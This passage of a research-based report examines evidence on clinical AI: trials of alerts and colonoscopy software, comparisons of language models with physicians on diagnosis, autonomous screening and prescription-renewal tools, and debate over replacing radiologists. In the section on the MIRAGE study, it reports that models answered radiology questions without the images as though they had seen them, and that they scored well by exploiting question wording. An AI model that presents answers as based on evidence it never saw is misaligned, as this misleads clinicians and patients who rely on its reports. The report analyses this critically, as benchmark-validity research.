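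The tool cost about 4 cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics was 15 cents lower. Fourteen patients in the AI group and 17 in the other group went to hospital or died, and the reviewers did not blame the tool for any of these cases. The trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

### Taiwan: a warning about hospital patients

At least one randomised trial of an inpatient warning system found fewer deaths. Lin and colleagues (2024), in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, studied 39 physicians and 15,965 hospital patients in Taiwan. Software used each patient's electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, to estimate their risk of dying. In the AI group, the physician received the result and a warning if the risk was high, and decided what to do.

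Within 90 days, 3.6% of the AI group and 4.3% of the other group had died, or about one fewer death for every 140 patients. The confidence interval for the reduction in the death rate runs from 1% to 30%, so the benefit could be very small. The reduction was mainly among patients with high-risk tracings, who also received more intensive care in the AI group. This difference in care makes the result more believable because it shows what physicians did differently.

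Among the high-risk patients, 2.4% died of heart disease without the warnings and 0.2% with them. Few treatments work that well, and chance probably explains part of the difference. Another hospital group should repeat the trial before anyone relies on it. The result also doesn't carry over to other alerts. A widely used sepsis warning from the records company Epic missed most cases in an outside test.

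### When a better process improves health

A warning helps a patient only if the clinician would otherwise have missed something important, the clinician acts on the warning, and the treatment works. The Taiwanese trial measured patient outcomes. Most other studies measure an earlier step, without showing whether patients benefited.

One example is software that analyses the camera picture during colonoscopy. Topol cites forty randomised trials in which it increased the detection of polyps and adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer, by more than 20%. The trials are strong evidence that physicians find more growths with the software. But most small growths never become cancer, so removing 20% more of them could prevent far less than 20% of cancers, and every removal carries some risk. It would take many years to find out how many cancers the software prevents.

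A trial can miss a tool's benefit if it measures health too soon. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a four-month-old boy who came to a Penda clinic with a fever and a stuffy nose. AI Consult flagged his fast heart rate, the clinical officer listened to his chest, and a specialist confirmed a congenital heart defect. The clinical officer says he would have gone home without the warning. His cold might well have been better two weeks later, and a trial like Penda's could then have counted him as a success whether or not the defect was found.

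Few companies have to show that a diagnostic AI product improves patient outcomes before they sell it. Most devices on the FDA's list of AI devices came through the 510(k) route, under which the maker must show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of 1,357 devices to a registered prospective trial, and only three to an evaluation of outcomes such as deaths, illness or readmissions. Industry led 32 of the 34 trials, according to TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits*. The search relied partly on trial links in the FDA's summaries, so it could easily have missed trials that independent researchers ran after a product went on sale. Even if 30 devices had been evaluated for such outcomes instead of three,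 about 98% would still lack that evidence.

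## Does AI diagnose better than physicians in direct comparisons?

When LLM-based software and an individual physician work from the same good written account of a patient, the software now picks the right diagnosis at least as often, and usually more often. Three comparisons published in *Science* and *Nature* in 2026 support this, and a fourth found similar results for treatment plans. All four used old records, published cases or actors, so none shows whether patients would be better off.

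### Seventy-six emergency patients in Boston

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, compared OpenAI's o1 with two attending physicians (fully trained senior doctors) on 76 patients from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. At each of three stages, the model and the physicians received the same text from the patient's record and listed up to five possible diagnoses. Two other physicians graded the lists from 0 to 5 without knowing who had written them. A 4 or 5 meant the list included the exact diagnosis or one very close to it.

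| Lists scoring 4 or 5, out of 76 | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage by a nurse | 51 (67.1%) | 42 (55.3%) | 38 (50.0%) |
| After the emergency physician's examination | 55 (72.4%) | 47 (61.8%) | 40 (52.6%) |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 62 (81.6%) | 60 (78.9%) | 53 (69.7%) |

The model's lead was largest at triage, when the record contained the least information. By admission it was only two patients ahead of Physician 1, while the two physicians differed by seven, so the model's lead could have been quite different with another pair of physicians. Both specialised in internal medicine, not emergency medicine.

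The blinding worked well. One grader answered "can't tell" for 84% of the lists and the other for 94%. But the graders gave a list the same score only 54% of the time before they settled their differences, so these results depend a fair amount on their judgement.

The same paper includes five experiments that tested an earlier version of the model, o1-preview, on written teaching cases. The largest gap was on questions about what to do next for a patient, where the median score was 89% for the model and 34% for physicians using their usual references. allenlimd, in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, argues that this gap is not clear evidence that the model is better. There were only five cases. Scoring by points also favours long answers, because a physician who writes down the two steps she would take first scores lower than a model that lists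 ten. The emergency test avoids most of this problem by capping every list at five.

On six older cases the model scored 97% and the physicians 74%, but the difference could be due to chance. The model was also not significantly better than physicians at listing the dangerous diagnoses that must not be missed, which matter a great deal in an emergency department.

### What the model never had to do

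One of the Boston patients had lupus, an autoimmune disease, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). The following details are invented, but the steps match the method in an earlier version of the study, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024).

Suppose she arrives with chest pain and can hardly finish a sentence. The triage nurse takes her pulse and blood pressure, decides how urgent she is, and types a short note with a presumptive diagnosis. The model receives only this information at the first stage. It can connect the lupus with the chest pain only if the nurse writes the lupus down, and it has no way to get that detail from a patient who was too breathless to mention it.

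An emergency physician then examines the patient, orders blood tests and a scan, and writes up his findings and reasoning. At the second stage the model receives all of this, so part of its answer may come from him. At admission it also receives the ward team's assessment and plan, which will often name the diagnosis they think most likely. The two physicians the model was compared with saw the same notes, so the comparison was fair. But the 82% at admission does not measure how the model would do with a patient whom nobody had examined.

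She is also in the study only because someone had already judged her ill enough to admit. The researchers picked patients at random from those admitted to general medicine or the medical intensive care unit. A man with similar pain from a pulled muscle goes home and never appears in the data. The study therefore cannot show how often o1 would have suggested heart disease for patients like him, and there are many of them in real waiting rooms.

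Besides diagnosing patients, emergency staff have to decide who to see first, who needs a bed and what treatment to give immediately. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI, criticized a press release claiming that the model had beaten doctors at emergency room decisions. He objected because the task was to give a second opinion on paper. Brodeur and colleagues call their experiment a proof of concept.

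### Choosing one test at a time

Microsoft's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) has to gather the information itself. Nori, Daswani and colleagues described the method in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), and *Science* published a larger version of the study on 22 October 2026.

Each case starts with two or three sentences about the patient. The system can then ask a question, order a test or commit to a diagnosis. A second language model, the gatekeeper, has the full case and reveals only what the system requests. If the original case has no result for a test, the gatekeeper generates a plausible one. The researchers first tried replying "not available", but this showed the system which tests the patient's real physicians had not thought worth doing. Physicians who checked 508 of the gatekeeper's replies flagged eight as possible problems and found none that leaked the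 diagnosis.

MAI-DxO is a single language model playing five roles:

- The first keeps a ranked list of the three likeliest diagnoses.
- The second picks up to three tests that would best tell them apart.
- The third argues against the favourite and suggests tests that could prove it wrong.
- The fourth looks for cheaper ways to learn the same thing.
- The fifth checks that the test names are valid and the reasoning is consistent.

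The third role addresses a weakness of language models. In a 2026 study by Rao and colleagues, as described by the company blog M3 Global Research, the models tended to settle on one diagnosis too early, when several were still possible.

In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. OpenAI's o3 model, working alone, suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and an EEG, and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. With MAI-DxO, the model asked about hand sanitizer before ordering anything, confirmed the answer with a blood test and got the diagnosis right for $795.

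Those costs are estimates from a simple formula:

$$\text{cost} = \$300 \times \text{visits} + \text{sum of test prices}$$

Consecutive questions count as one visit, which ends when the system orders a test. Another program converts each test into an American billing code and looks up its price in a large health system's 2023 list. A language model estimates the price for the fewer than 2% of tests without a matching code. The total leaves out waiting time, discomfort and complications, so a biopsy costs the same whether or not it causes bleeding.

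IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* reports Microsoft's claim that MAI-DxO's tests cost between a third and a half as much as those the physicians chose. This probably does not hold for every setting of the system. With GPT-5, complex cases cost about $5,400 each, while the physicians in the 2025 version averaged $2,963. No hospital has yet saved money this way.

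### Did the physicians work as they normally do?

MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and generalist physicians correctly diagnosed 36.1%. On 325 emergency admissions, the figures were 80.3% and 46.8%. Headlines such as *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026) are based on a different group of physicians, who worked without reference materials and correctly diagnosed 22% of the complex cases. The system was nearly four times as accurate as that group and 2.3 times as accurate as the physicians who had references.

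The 2025 version tested physicians only under the harder condition. Its 21 generalists could not use search engines, language models or any other online medical source, and they spent an average of 11.8 minutes on a case. The ban was reasonable because the journal's cases are online and a search might have turned up the answer, but physicians don't work without these sources when a case baffles them.

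Letting physicians look things up does not make the comparison realistic either, because a family doctor would send a patient like these to a specialist, and several specialists might discuss her case. UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* points out that neither specialists nor teams took part. Nori and colleagues also ask whether such a system should be compared with one physician or a whole hospital team. The result is good evidence that the software has more knowledge of rare diseases than any one generalist, but it does not show that the software would outperform a hospital.

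The journal cases are also all difficult. None of the patients is healthy or has a harmless complaint, so the researchers could not measure false positives. A system that always looks for something rare would do well on this test but could harm patients in a family practice, where most headaches have no serious cause.

The emergency cases are more ordinary, but some of the recorded diagnoses used to score answers were wrong. According to Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis*, clinicians reviewed 71 of the records in the set and corrected the diagnosis in 13. If the other records contained errors at the same rate and nobody corrected them, a perfect diagnostician would score only about 82%, and software that repeated the original physicians' mistakes could score higher. Small differences between systems that score 80% to 85% on this set therefore mean little.

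Most of the accuracy comes from the underlying model and not from Microsoft's five roles. UA.News and Inc. Russia, a business news site, give these results for the complex cases:

| Model | Alone | With MAI-DxO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | nearly 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72% | nearly 87% |
| GPT-5 | 78.9% | about 83% |

With GPT-5, the roles helped more with cost, cutting the estimate by about $3,000 a case. On the emergency cases, they made almost no difference to accuracy or cost. A hospital with ordinary emergency patients might do just as well with the plain model.

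### Simulated hospitals and simulated patients

MIRA, from a team at the Technical University of Dresden and Heidelberg University, works inside a copy of a hospital's electronic records. The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies* describes how MIRA takes a history, orders tests, interprets the results and writes a treatment plan, choosing from more than 85,000 options. A second AI agent plays the patient and answers from the real patient's record.

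MIRA's test included more than 500 emergency cases. On a subset of 311 that physicians also diagnosed, MIRA was right in 87.8% of cases, compared with 78.1% for four experienced specialists and 71.1% for a mixed group of residents and specialists. Across the full set, MIRA did best on appendicitis (98.6%) and worst on pneumonia (72.4%). The cases covered only eight categories of disease, so the test provides little evidence of how accurate MIRA would be for patients with other diseases or with nothing seriously wrong.

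MIRA also never missed a patient who needed admission, but this means little without the number of unnecessary admissions. Specialists who reviewed the recommendations without knowing their source found no dangerous drug interactions, though the team acknowledges that a small share of patients would have received care that departed from best practice.

The physicians worked in German emergency departments, while the records came from MIMIC-IV, a public American database, so the physicians may have lost some points for habits that are normal in Germany. MIMIC-IV may also have been in the language models' training data, which would inflate MIRA's score. Both MIMIC-IV and the emergency set that Microsoft used hold records from Beth Israel Deaconess. Three of the four comparisons therefore used emergency patients from one Boston hospital, which makes them less independent than they look.

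One study compared treatment plans from Google's AMIE with those of 21 primary care physicians. Actors played patients in 100 scenarios, each spread over several visits, and typed their answers to either AMIE or a physician. Specialists rated AMIE's plan for the first visit as appropriate in 95% of cases and the physicians' plan in 72%. In an earlier version of the study, *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (2025), specialists preferred AMIE's management reasoning more often than the physicians', but judged them equal about half the time.

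The text-chat format suited a language model better than it suited physicians, who don't usually work by typing to strangers and could not see whether a patient looked ill or hesitated before answering. Julie Jacko, a professor of health informatics who was not involved, said that many of AMIE's advantages were in the precision and completeness of its plans, not in clear differences in clinical correctness. A complete plan is useful if the next clinician relies on it, but completeness matters less if the physician knew the missing step and didn't type it.

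### Answering questions about an X-ray without seeing it

These systems worked mainly from text. General models also accept images, and some score well on sets of radiology questions. In *MIRAGE* (2026), researchers gave models such questions without the images. The models could still score well and answer as though they had seen the images, which the researchers call a mirage.

They also trained a small text-only model on questions and answers with the images removed. On new questions from a chest radiology benchmark, it beat all the leading image-reading models and the human radiologists.

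The wording of a question can give away the answer. Suppose someone writing questions from old radiology reports tends to ask "Is there fluid around the lung?" when the report mentions fluid. If the answer is yes 80% of the time, a program that always says yes scores 80% without using the images. A radiologist who examines every image carefully but disagrees with the answer key in a quarter of cases scores only 75%.

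Developers have usually checked for questions that a model can answer without the image by telling it that there is no image and asking it to guess. MIRAGE found that guessing does not fully explain models' success without images, so this check can miss such questions. A better test also swaps in a different image or rephrases the question. If the answer stays the same when the X-ray is replaced with another patient's, the model is probably not using the X-ray.

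Given this finding, a general model outscoring radiologists on a question set is weak evidence that the model can read scans. The finding does not show that all software is unable to read them. The mammography program in the Swedish trial received images without questions, so it had no wording to exploit. A convincing comparison would give both sides complete scans, including healthy ones, along with the patient's history and earlier images. None of the 2026 studies described here did this with current general models.

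### Old models, and the first real patients

Medical publishing is slower than AI development. OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, and *Science* published the Boston results in April 2026, the same month GPT-5.5 came out. Newer models have also replaced the ones used in MIRA (GPT-4o and o1-preview) and AMIE (Gemini 1.5 Flash). When Google's researchers applied AMIE's design to the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash, its advantage over the model alone almost disappeared.

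The published scores therefore probably understate what current software can do with a written case, although GPT-5.5 on its own did worse than GPT-5 on Microsoft's complex cases. A better model also does not fix a weak study design. For example, a test on admitted patients cannot measure how the model treats people who should go home. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that nearly half of clinical AI studies still use simulated scenarios instead of real patient data.

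Google has begun to test AMIE with real patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), patients at a primary care clinic chatted with AMIE before an urgent appointment, and their physician could read the transcript and a summary. Physicians thought the chat had definitely or probably changed what they did in 57% of cases, and that it had not in 18%. They compared AMIE's summaries to the work of a third-year medical student, and said they could spend less of the visit gathering facts and more checking them. In 16 of the 60 surveys, the physician had no chance to read anything beforehand.

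These are physicians' opinions about their own visits, and a changed decision may be better or worse. Inc. Russia reports that in October Google and Beth Israel published a study in *The Lancet* of AMIE in real urgent care visits, with physicians watching the conversations live. This is probably the same project.

Microsoft plans its own study at Beth Israel. Patients who agree will use MAI-DxO alongside their normal care, and researchers will compare its recommendations with the physicians' decisions. *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) says that the first task will be sorting patients in emergency waiting rooms, so the study would finally include people who turn out to have nothing serious. Nobody has to act on the software's advice, which keeps patients safe but means the study cannot show whether acting on it would help them. Testing that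 takes a randomised trial like the Kenyan one, in which a language model improved clinicians' decisions on paper without a clear benefit to patients.

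## Which clinical decisions does software already make without a physician?

For decades, public defibrillators have analysed heart rhythms and determined whether to give a shock, because there is usually no physician to ask. Some diagnostic AI now also works without a physician, screening people with diabetes for eye disease in the United States, clearing normal chest X-rays in Europe and discharging patients with harmless skin lesions in England. Utah has also allowed the company Doctronic to renew prescriptions by software, although physicians still approved every renewal until at least July 2026.

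| Software | Decision | Left out | If unsure | Who follows up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LumineticsCore | Refer to an eye specialist, or retest in a year | People under 22, pregnant women, people with eye symptoms or known serious retinopathy | Staff retake the photographs or refer the patient | The specialist, or the primary care clinic |
| ChestLink | Report a chest X-ray as normal | Children | A radiologist reads the X-ray | The doctor who ordered the X-ray |
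| DERM | Discharge, or send to a dermatologist | Children, and lesions that are hard to photograph, such as those under a nail | A dermatologist reviews the case | The dermatologist, or the family doctor if the lesion changes |
| Doctronic | Renew an existing prescription | Controlled drugs, new prescriptions, changes of dose | A physician licensed in Utah decides | Doctronic's physicians and the pharmacist |

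Each program handles one narrow question for a restricted group of people, and a clinician takes the cases it cannot settle. These limits make the task much easier than general diagnosis. A patient with blurred vision, for example, should go straight to an eye specialist instead of being screened by software. The most dangerous error for the three image programs is to clear someone who is ill, while a wrong approval by Doctronic gives the patient a drug they should not get.

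### Diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina long before a patient notices anything. Treatment can prevent much of the resulting blindness, but many people skip the yearly examination. With LumineticsCore, formerly called IDx-DR, staff at an ordinary clinic photograph both eyes and get a result within minutes.

The FDA authorised IDx-DR, which detects diabetic retinopathy, in 2018 after a trial by Abràmoff and colleagues at ten primary care sites. They enrolled 900 people and could fully analyse 819, of whom 198 had more than mild retinopathy. Measured against expert readings of more detailed images, the software had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. About one in 23 of the patients it cleared had more than mild retinopathy. The disease usually progresses slowly, so the next yearly test may catch a missed case, but only if the patient returns.

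The strongest newer evidence is about whether patients attend screening. Wolf and colleagues randomised 164 people with diabetes aged 8 to 21, all younger than the FDA's authorisation covers. Everyone offered the AI test at their diabetes clinic completed it, while 22% of the comparison group saw the eye specialist they were referred to. Of those with an abnormal AI result, 64% then saw a specialist.

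Suppose 100 such patients have retinopathy and the software is as sensitive as it was in adults. It finds 87, and about 56 of those see a specialist. If all 100 are instead referred to a specialist who never misses a case, but only 22 turn up, the other 78 go undiagnosed. The software's advantage would be much smaller in a clinic where most patients attend their appointments.

The FDA has since authorised rival products, including EyeArt and AEYE-DS. Use grew slowly at first. Wu and colleagues found only about 15,000 claims for AI eye examinations in a large American insurance database running to mid-2023.

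### Normal chest X-rays

Oxipit, a Lithuanian company, obtained European certification for ChestLink in 2022. The software searches a chest X-ray for 75 kinds of abnormality. If it rules them all out with high confidence, it issues a normal report. Otherwise, a radiologist reads the image. Oxipit recommends that a hospital first run ChestLink on old X-rays, then have radiologists check its reports, and only then let it report alone.

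Plesner and colleagues tested ChestLink on past X-rays from 1,529 patients at four Copenhagen hospitals. It flagged 99.1% of the abnormal X-rays and missed only one with a critical finding. The radiologists' original reports had identified 72.3% of the abnormal X-rays and 93.5% of the critical ones. The 72.3% figure slightly understates the radiologists' performance, because they often leave trivial findings out of a report. ChestLink was cautious about clearing X-rays, which limited how much work it could save. It cleared 120 of the 429 normal X-rays, or 7.8% of the total.

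If software cleared 30% of 100,000 X-rays as normal and missed an important finding in 0.1% of those, radiologists would have 30,000 fewer X-rays to read, saving 500 hours at a minute each, but 30 patients would be wrongly cleared.

The software's effect depends on how many of those 30 patients the radiologists would have missed themselves. It adds 10 missed patients if they would have missed 20, and 28 if they would have missed only 2. The hospital could still miss fewer findings overall if the time saved let radiologists catch enough extra findings in the other 70,000 X-rays to more than offset the added misses.

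The Copenhagen study cannot provide this number. Its radiologists missed 6.5% of critical X-rays overall, but the findings the software misses may also be harder for people to see. To measure it, a hospital could mix unmarked X-rays that the software had cleared into the radiologists' normal worklist and have a panel check the reports. Anyone proposing to extend automatic clearing to whole hospital radiology departments should have that result first.

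The assumed 0.1% also needs testing. Of the 130 X-rays that ChestLink cleared in Copenhagen, 10 (7.7%) were abnormal. The share was so high because almost three-quarters of the study's X-rays were abnormal. If only 10% were abnormal, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the software would clear about 25% of all X-rays, and 0.36% of those cleared would be abnormal in some way, important or not. Routine X-rays ordered by family doctors are therefore a safer place to start than X-rays of hospital inpatients.

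### Skin lesions

In England, family doctors refer patients with suspicious moles to an urgent cancer pathway, and most of these patients do not have cancer. At hospitals that use DERM, software made by the British company Skin Analytics, staff photograph the lesion with a smartphone and a magnifying lens. DERM classifies it as one of several cancers, a precancerous growth or a benign lesion. At first, dermatologists also checked the lesions that DERM classified as benign. Some hospitals have since dropped that check, so patients there can go home without a dermatologist seeing their photographs.

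Reviewers working for the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the English health service, pooled the studies and estimated that DERM detects 96.1% of cancers (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 65.4% of lesions that aren't cancer (its specificity). If 1,000 patients had one lesion each and 60 of the lesions were cancers, DERM would clear about 617 patients, including about two with cancer, and dermatologists would see the other 383 instead of all 1,000.

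The true number of missed cancers may be higher. Surgeons seldom remove a lesion that looks harmless, so studies often rely on a dermatologist's opinion that it was benign. NICE also found little evidence on people with black or brown skin. In May 2025 it provisionally recommended that the health service use DERM for three years while hospitals collect better data.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

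Utah runs a regulatory sandbox that waives particular rules so that a company can test a product. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which both sides signed in October 2025, describes how Doctronic renews prescriptions. The patient first proves her identity through an outside company, probably CLEAR or ID.me, and photographs her pill bottle. The software reads the label and checks the prescription network Surescripts for a more recent prescription. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and blood tests, and compares her answers with clinical guidelines.

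If the software approves, the pharmacy receives a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, marked as coming from an AI system. The pharmacist can refer it to a Doctronic physician, and the patient can ask for a human review at any point. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports a price of $4 and a list of 190 medicines. The list includes apixaban, which prevents blood clots but can cause serious bleeding, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats but can also cause them.

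Under the agreement, physicians approve renewals for the first 250 patients before the prescriptions reach the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they review renewals afterwards, and then they check a sample of 5% to 10% each month. Becker's Hospital Review reports that the 250-patient requirement applies separately to each class of medicine, which would keep physicians approving renewals in advance for much longer.

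Becker's Hospital Review also described the pilot in January as working "without physician involvement", which was premature because Doctronic was still an assistive system. About three months after the launch, a licensed practitioner still had to authorise every request, according to the state's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy). In July, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported that this was still the case and that the company expected to move to full automation soon.

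It is less clear what has happened since then. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), patients made 2,317 requests from January through September, and the AI completed fewer than 600. That figure does not show how many renewals, if any, went out before a physician saw them. The original agreement lasted 12 months, so it needed an extension in October. Nonalgorithmic described the service as still running in November.

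TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives results for the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It referred the other 28% to a physician, who thought the referral overcautious in 31% of cases. For 1,000 requests, that works out as follows:

| Software's decision | Physician agreed | Physician did not |
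|---|---|---|
| Renew (720) | 655 | 65 wanted more information |
| Refer to a physician (280) | 193 | 87 thought it overcautious |

Without the review, the 65 patients would have received their medicine before anyone obtained the information the physician wanted, such as a laboratory result. The delay in getting that information may not have harmed many of them. According to the state's status page, no one had reported a serious safety incident, and Doctronic rated the risk in the disputed cases as minor to moderate at most. But the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the state has begun an independent review, which Nonalgorithmic says uses ten volunteer clinicians.

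Doctronic now claims 97% agreement with physicians and no adverse events. Nonalgorithmic reports that two reviewing physicians both disagreed with the AI on 13 renewals and flagged them for safety. Even if 600 renewals caused no harm, the true rate of harm could be as high as about 1 in 200.

The main medical objection is that the software may lack patients' laboratory results. In *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Jaiswal and colleagues noted that nothing public shows it can access a patient's test results or physician's notes, and that its rules cannot escalate a case based on data it does not have. Levothyroxine, a thyroid drug on the list, requires blood tests for safe use. The software can ask whether the patient has had a test, but her answer may not include a result that should change the dose.

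Doctronic replies in its proposal to the state that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) also compares access to health records with the information available in ordinary renewals. Ordinary renewals are the right comparison, but a clinic renewing a drug for its own patient usually has the patient's records, even if nobody opens them. A trial could compare the software with ordinary renewals by counting overdue tests, drug interactions and hospital visits. It should also count patients who run out of medicine, since slow renewals can also cause harm.

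Utah's medical licensing board says it learned of the pilot only after the agreement existed (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). In April, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused, saying that physicians were still reviewing every recommendation. The state has since removed two drugs from the list, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

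### Newer pilots

Utah has set a stricter test for Legion, a company that renews psychiatric medicines. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires the software to reach more than 98% agreement with physicians on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000. That allows at most four disagreements in the first group and nine in the second. Doctronic's early rate of 91% would probably have failed, though the two programmes may not count agreement in the same way. The software must also hand the patient to a clinician at any sign of suicidal thoughts, mania or pregnancy.

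Nolla Health's acne app goes beyond renewals by issuing first prescriptions. The patient scans her face, and the software scores her acne, then uses the score and her medical history to choose among eight creams and gels. HealthDay reports that physicians review the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they are sent. For the next 400 patients, the software sends the prescription first and a physician reviews it in a weekly check. These patients therefore get a drug before any clinician has approved it, although a clinician's name appears on the prescription. Acne creams are a cautious choice for this experiment because their most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling.

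The service opened in October 2026, when Utah also announced two other pilots. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes one from August AI for refills and one from Expect Fitness for pelvic floor exercises. Clinicians review the output of both at first, and HealthDay says each company needs the regulators' written approval to reduce that oversight.

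Hospitals are moving more slowly. Utah signed agreements that let Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health test AI tools and report the results, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). The university's chief innovation officer spoke of keeping a human in the loop, so the agreements are not yet evidence that hospital software acts alone.

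### A disputed case about payment

An insurer's software can also affect care by influencing how long the insurer pays for it. UnitedHealth's nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need a nursing home or rehabilitation after leaving hospital, based on a comparison with earlier patients. In November 2023 the families of two patients who had died sued the company in federal court in Minnesota, alleging that it used these estimates in place of physicians' judgement to cut off payment for people in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of US public health insurance for older people.

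One of the patients, Gene Lokken, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. According to the complaint, UnitedHealth stopped paying for his care after 19 days of therapy, and his family then paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died. The complaint also alleges that managers told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the estimate. For a 20-day stay, 1% is about five hours, which would leave an employee almost no room to disagree with the estimate.

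UnitedHealth responds that nH Predict helps staff and families plan care and does not make coverage decisions. The company says those decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's insurance plan.

The complaint's best-known figure is a 90% error rate, based on how often patients who appealed a denial won. According to the complaint, only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. At those rates, if 10,000 patients received denials, 20 would appeal and 18 would win, but nobody would review the other 9,980 cases. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the 90% cannot be taken as the error rate for all denials. With so few appeals, many wrong denials could also go unnoticed.

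In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the claims for breach of contract and breach of good faith go ahead, without deciding whether the allegations were true. Those claims rest on plan documents in which UnitedHealth told members that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions.

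## Who wants to replace physicians with software, and why?

Mitchell Katz runs NYC Health + Hospitals, the largest public hospital system in the United States. On 25 March 2026, he told a Crain's New York Business forum that hospitals "could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment" if they were ready to take on the regulatory challenge.

Katz's proposal was narrower, according to Radiology Business' *CEO of America's largest public hospital system says he's ready to replace*. Software would read mammograms first, radiologists would check only the ones it flagged as abnormal, and no physician would see the rest. Katz, who trained in internal medicine, favors this because radiologists have become more expensive as demand for imaging has grown, and because he thinks AI could give more women access to breast screening.

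He asked the other chief executives on the panel whether there was any reason not to push New York State to allow this. Sandra Scott, who runs One Brooklyn Health, a small hospital with tight margins, said it "would be a game-changer". The executives were also open to AI taking over some other clinicians' roles, according to *Hospital CEO Says He Would Replace Radiologists with AI Right Now*.

Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, said on a podcast that AI had already taken over radiologists' core work. *Radiology Business* called the claim false. Some scholars have argued in *JAMA* for autonomous care.

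### The radiologists' reply

Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist in San Diego, told Radiology Business that AI-only reading "would immediately result in patient harm and death". The president of the Doctors Council, a union that represents physicians in Katz's hospitals, supported technology that strengthens physicians' judgement but not technology that replaces it (Quee, 2026, *Doctors Council Response to Comments Made by Mitch Katz*). John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, said in November that AI would not be a substitute for doctors, though they would have to accept using it (Southwick, 2026, *What the AMA CEO Said About AI at the HLTH USA Conference*).

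In *Radiologists Respond to CEO Claim of AI Replacing Radiologists* (Hall, 2026), Marc Succi of Harvard Medical School compares radiology to flying. He points out that planes have been able to fly almost by themselves for decades but still carry two pilots, and says he would choose the plane with pilots even if he knew the data. This preference supports keeping radiologists only if they catch the software's errors.

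A case from British Columbia is a better argument against replacing "a great deal of radiologists". Hu (2026), in *DASH Commentary*, describes a patient with abdominal pain whose scan showed small pockets of gas and a slight haze near one loop of bowel. The haze could have meant nothing. Physicians concluded that an ulcer had perforated the bowel, which required immediate surgery, only after considering the physical examination, blood tests and earlier scans and talking to the emergency physician. Hu, a trainee radiologist who worked for ten years as an AI engineer, writes that no current tool can do this. Even software that read mammograms perfectly would not do most of a hospital radiologist's work.

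### Three wrong results in 10,000

David Lubarsky, who runs the Westchester Medical Center Health Network, told the same forum that his network already uses AI on mammograms and that the AI is "actually better than human beings". Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026) attributes that quote to Katz. Lubarsky said that for women who aren't at high risk, a negative result is wrong only about 3 times in 10,000.

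That is a negative predictive value of 99.97%. The same number appears in the sales material of ScreenPoint Medical, which makes Transpara, the program used in the Swedish screening trial. *Transpara® Breast AI* credits the figure to "clinical research" without naming a study. Imaging Technology News (2023) printed it for scans that score 1 to 7 out of 10, three years before the forum. The connection to Transpara is likely but unproven, because news reports do not name Westchester's software.

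If 6 women in 1,000 have cancer, telling every woman she is cancer-free would be right 99.4% of the time and wrong 60 times in 10,000. Being wrong 3 times in 10,000 is still a large improvement.

But the number of wrong results depends on which cancers the researchers count. *Artificial Intelligence Evaluation of 122 969 Mammography Examinations* ran Transpara on old Norwegian mammograms that two radiologists had already read. The software rated 83,870 of them as low risk, with a score of 1 to 7. Some of these women had cancer:

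| Cancers among low-risk mammograms | Number | Per 10,000 | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by radiologists at that screening | 33 | 3.9 | 99.96% |
| Diagnosed in the two years after a clear result | 62 | 7.4 | – |
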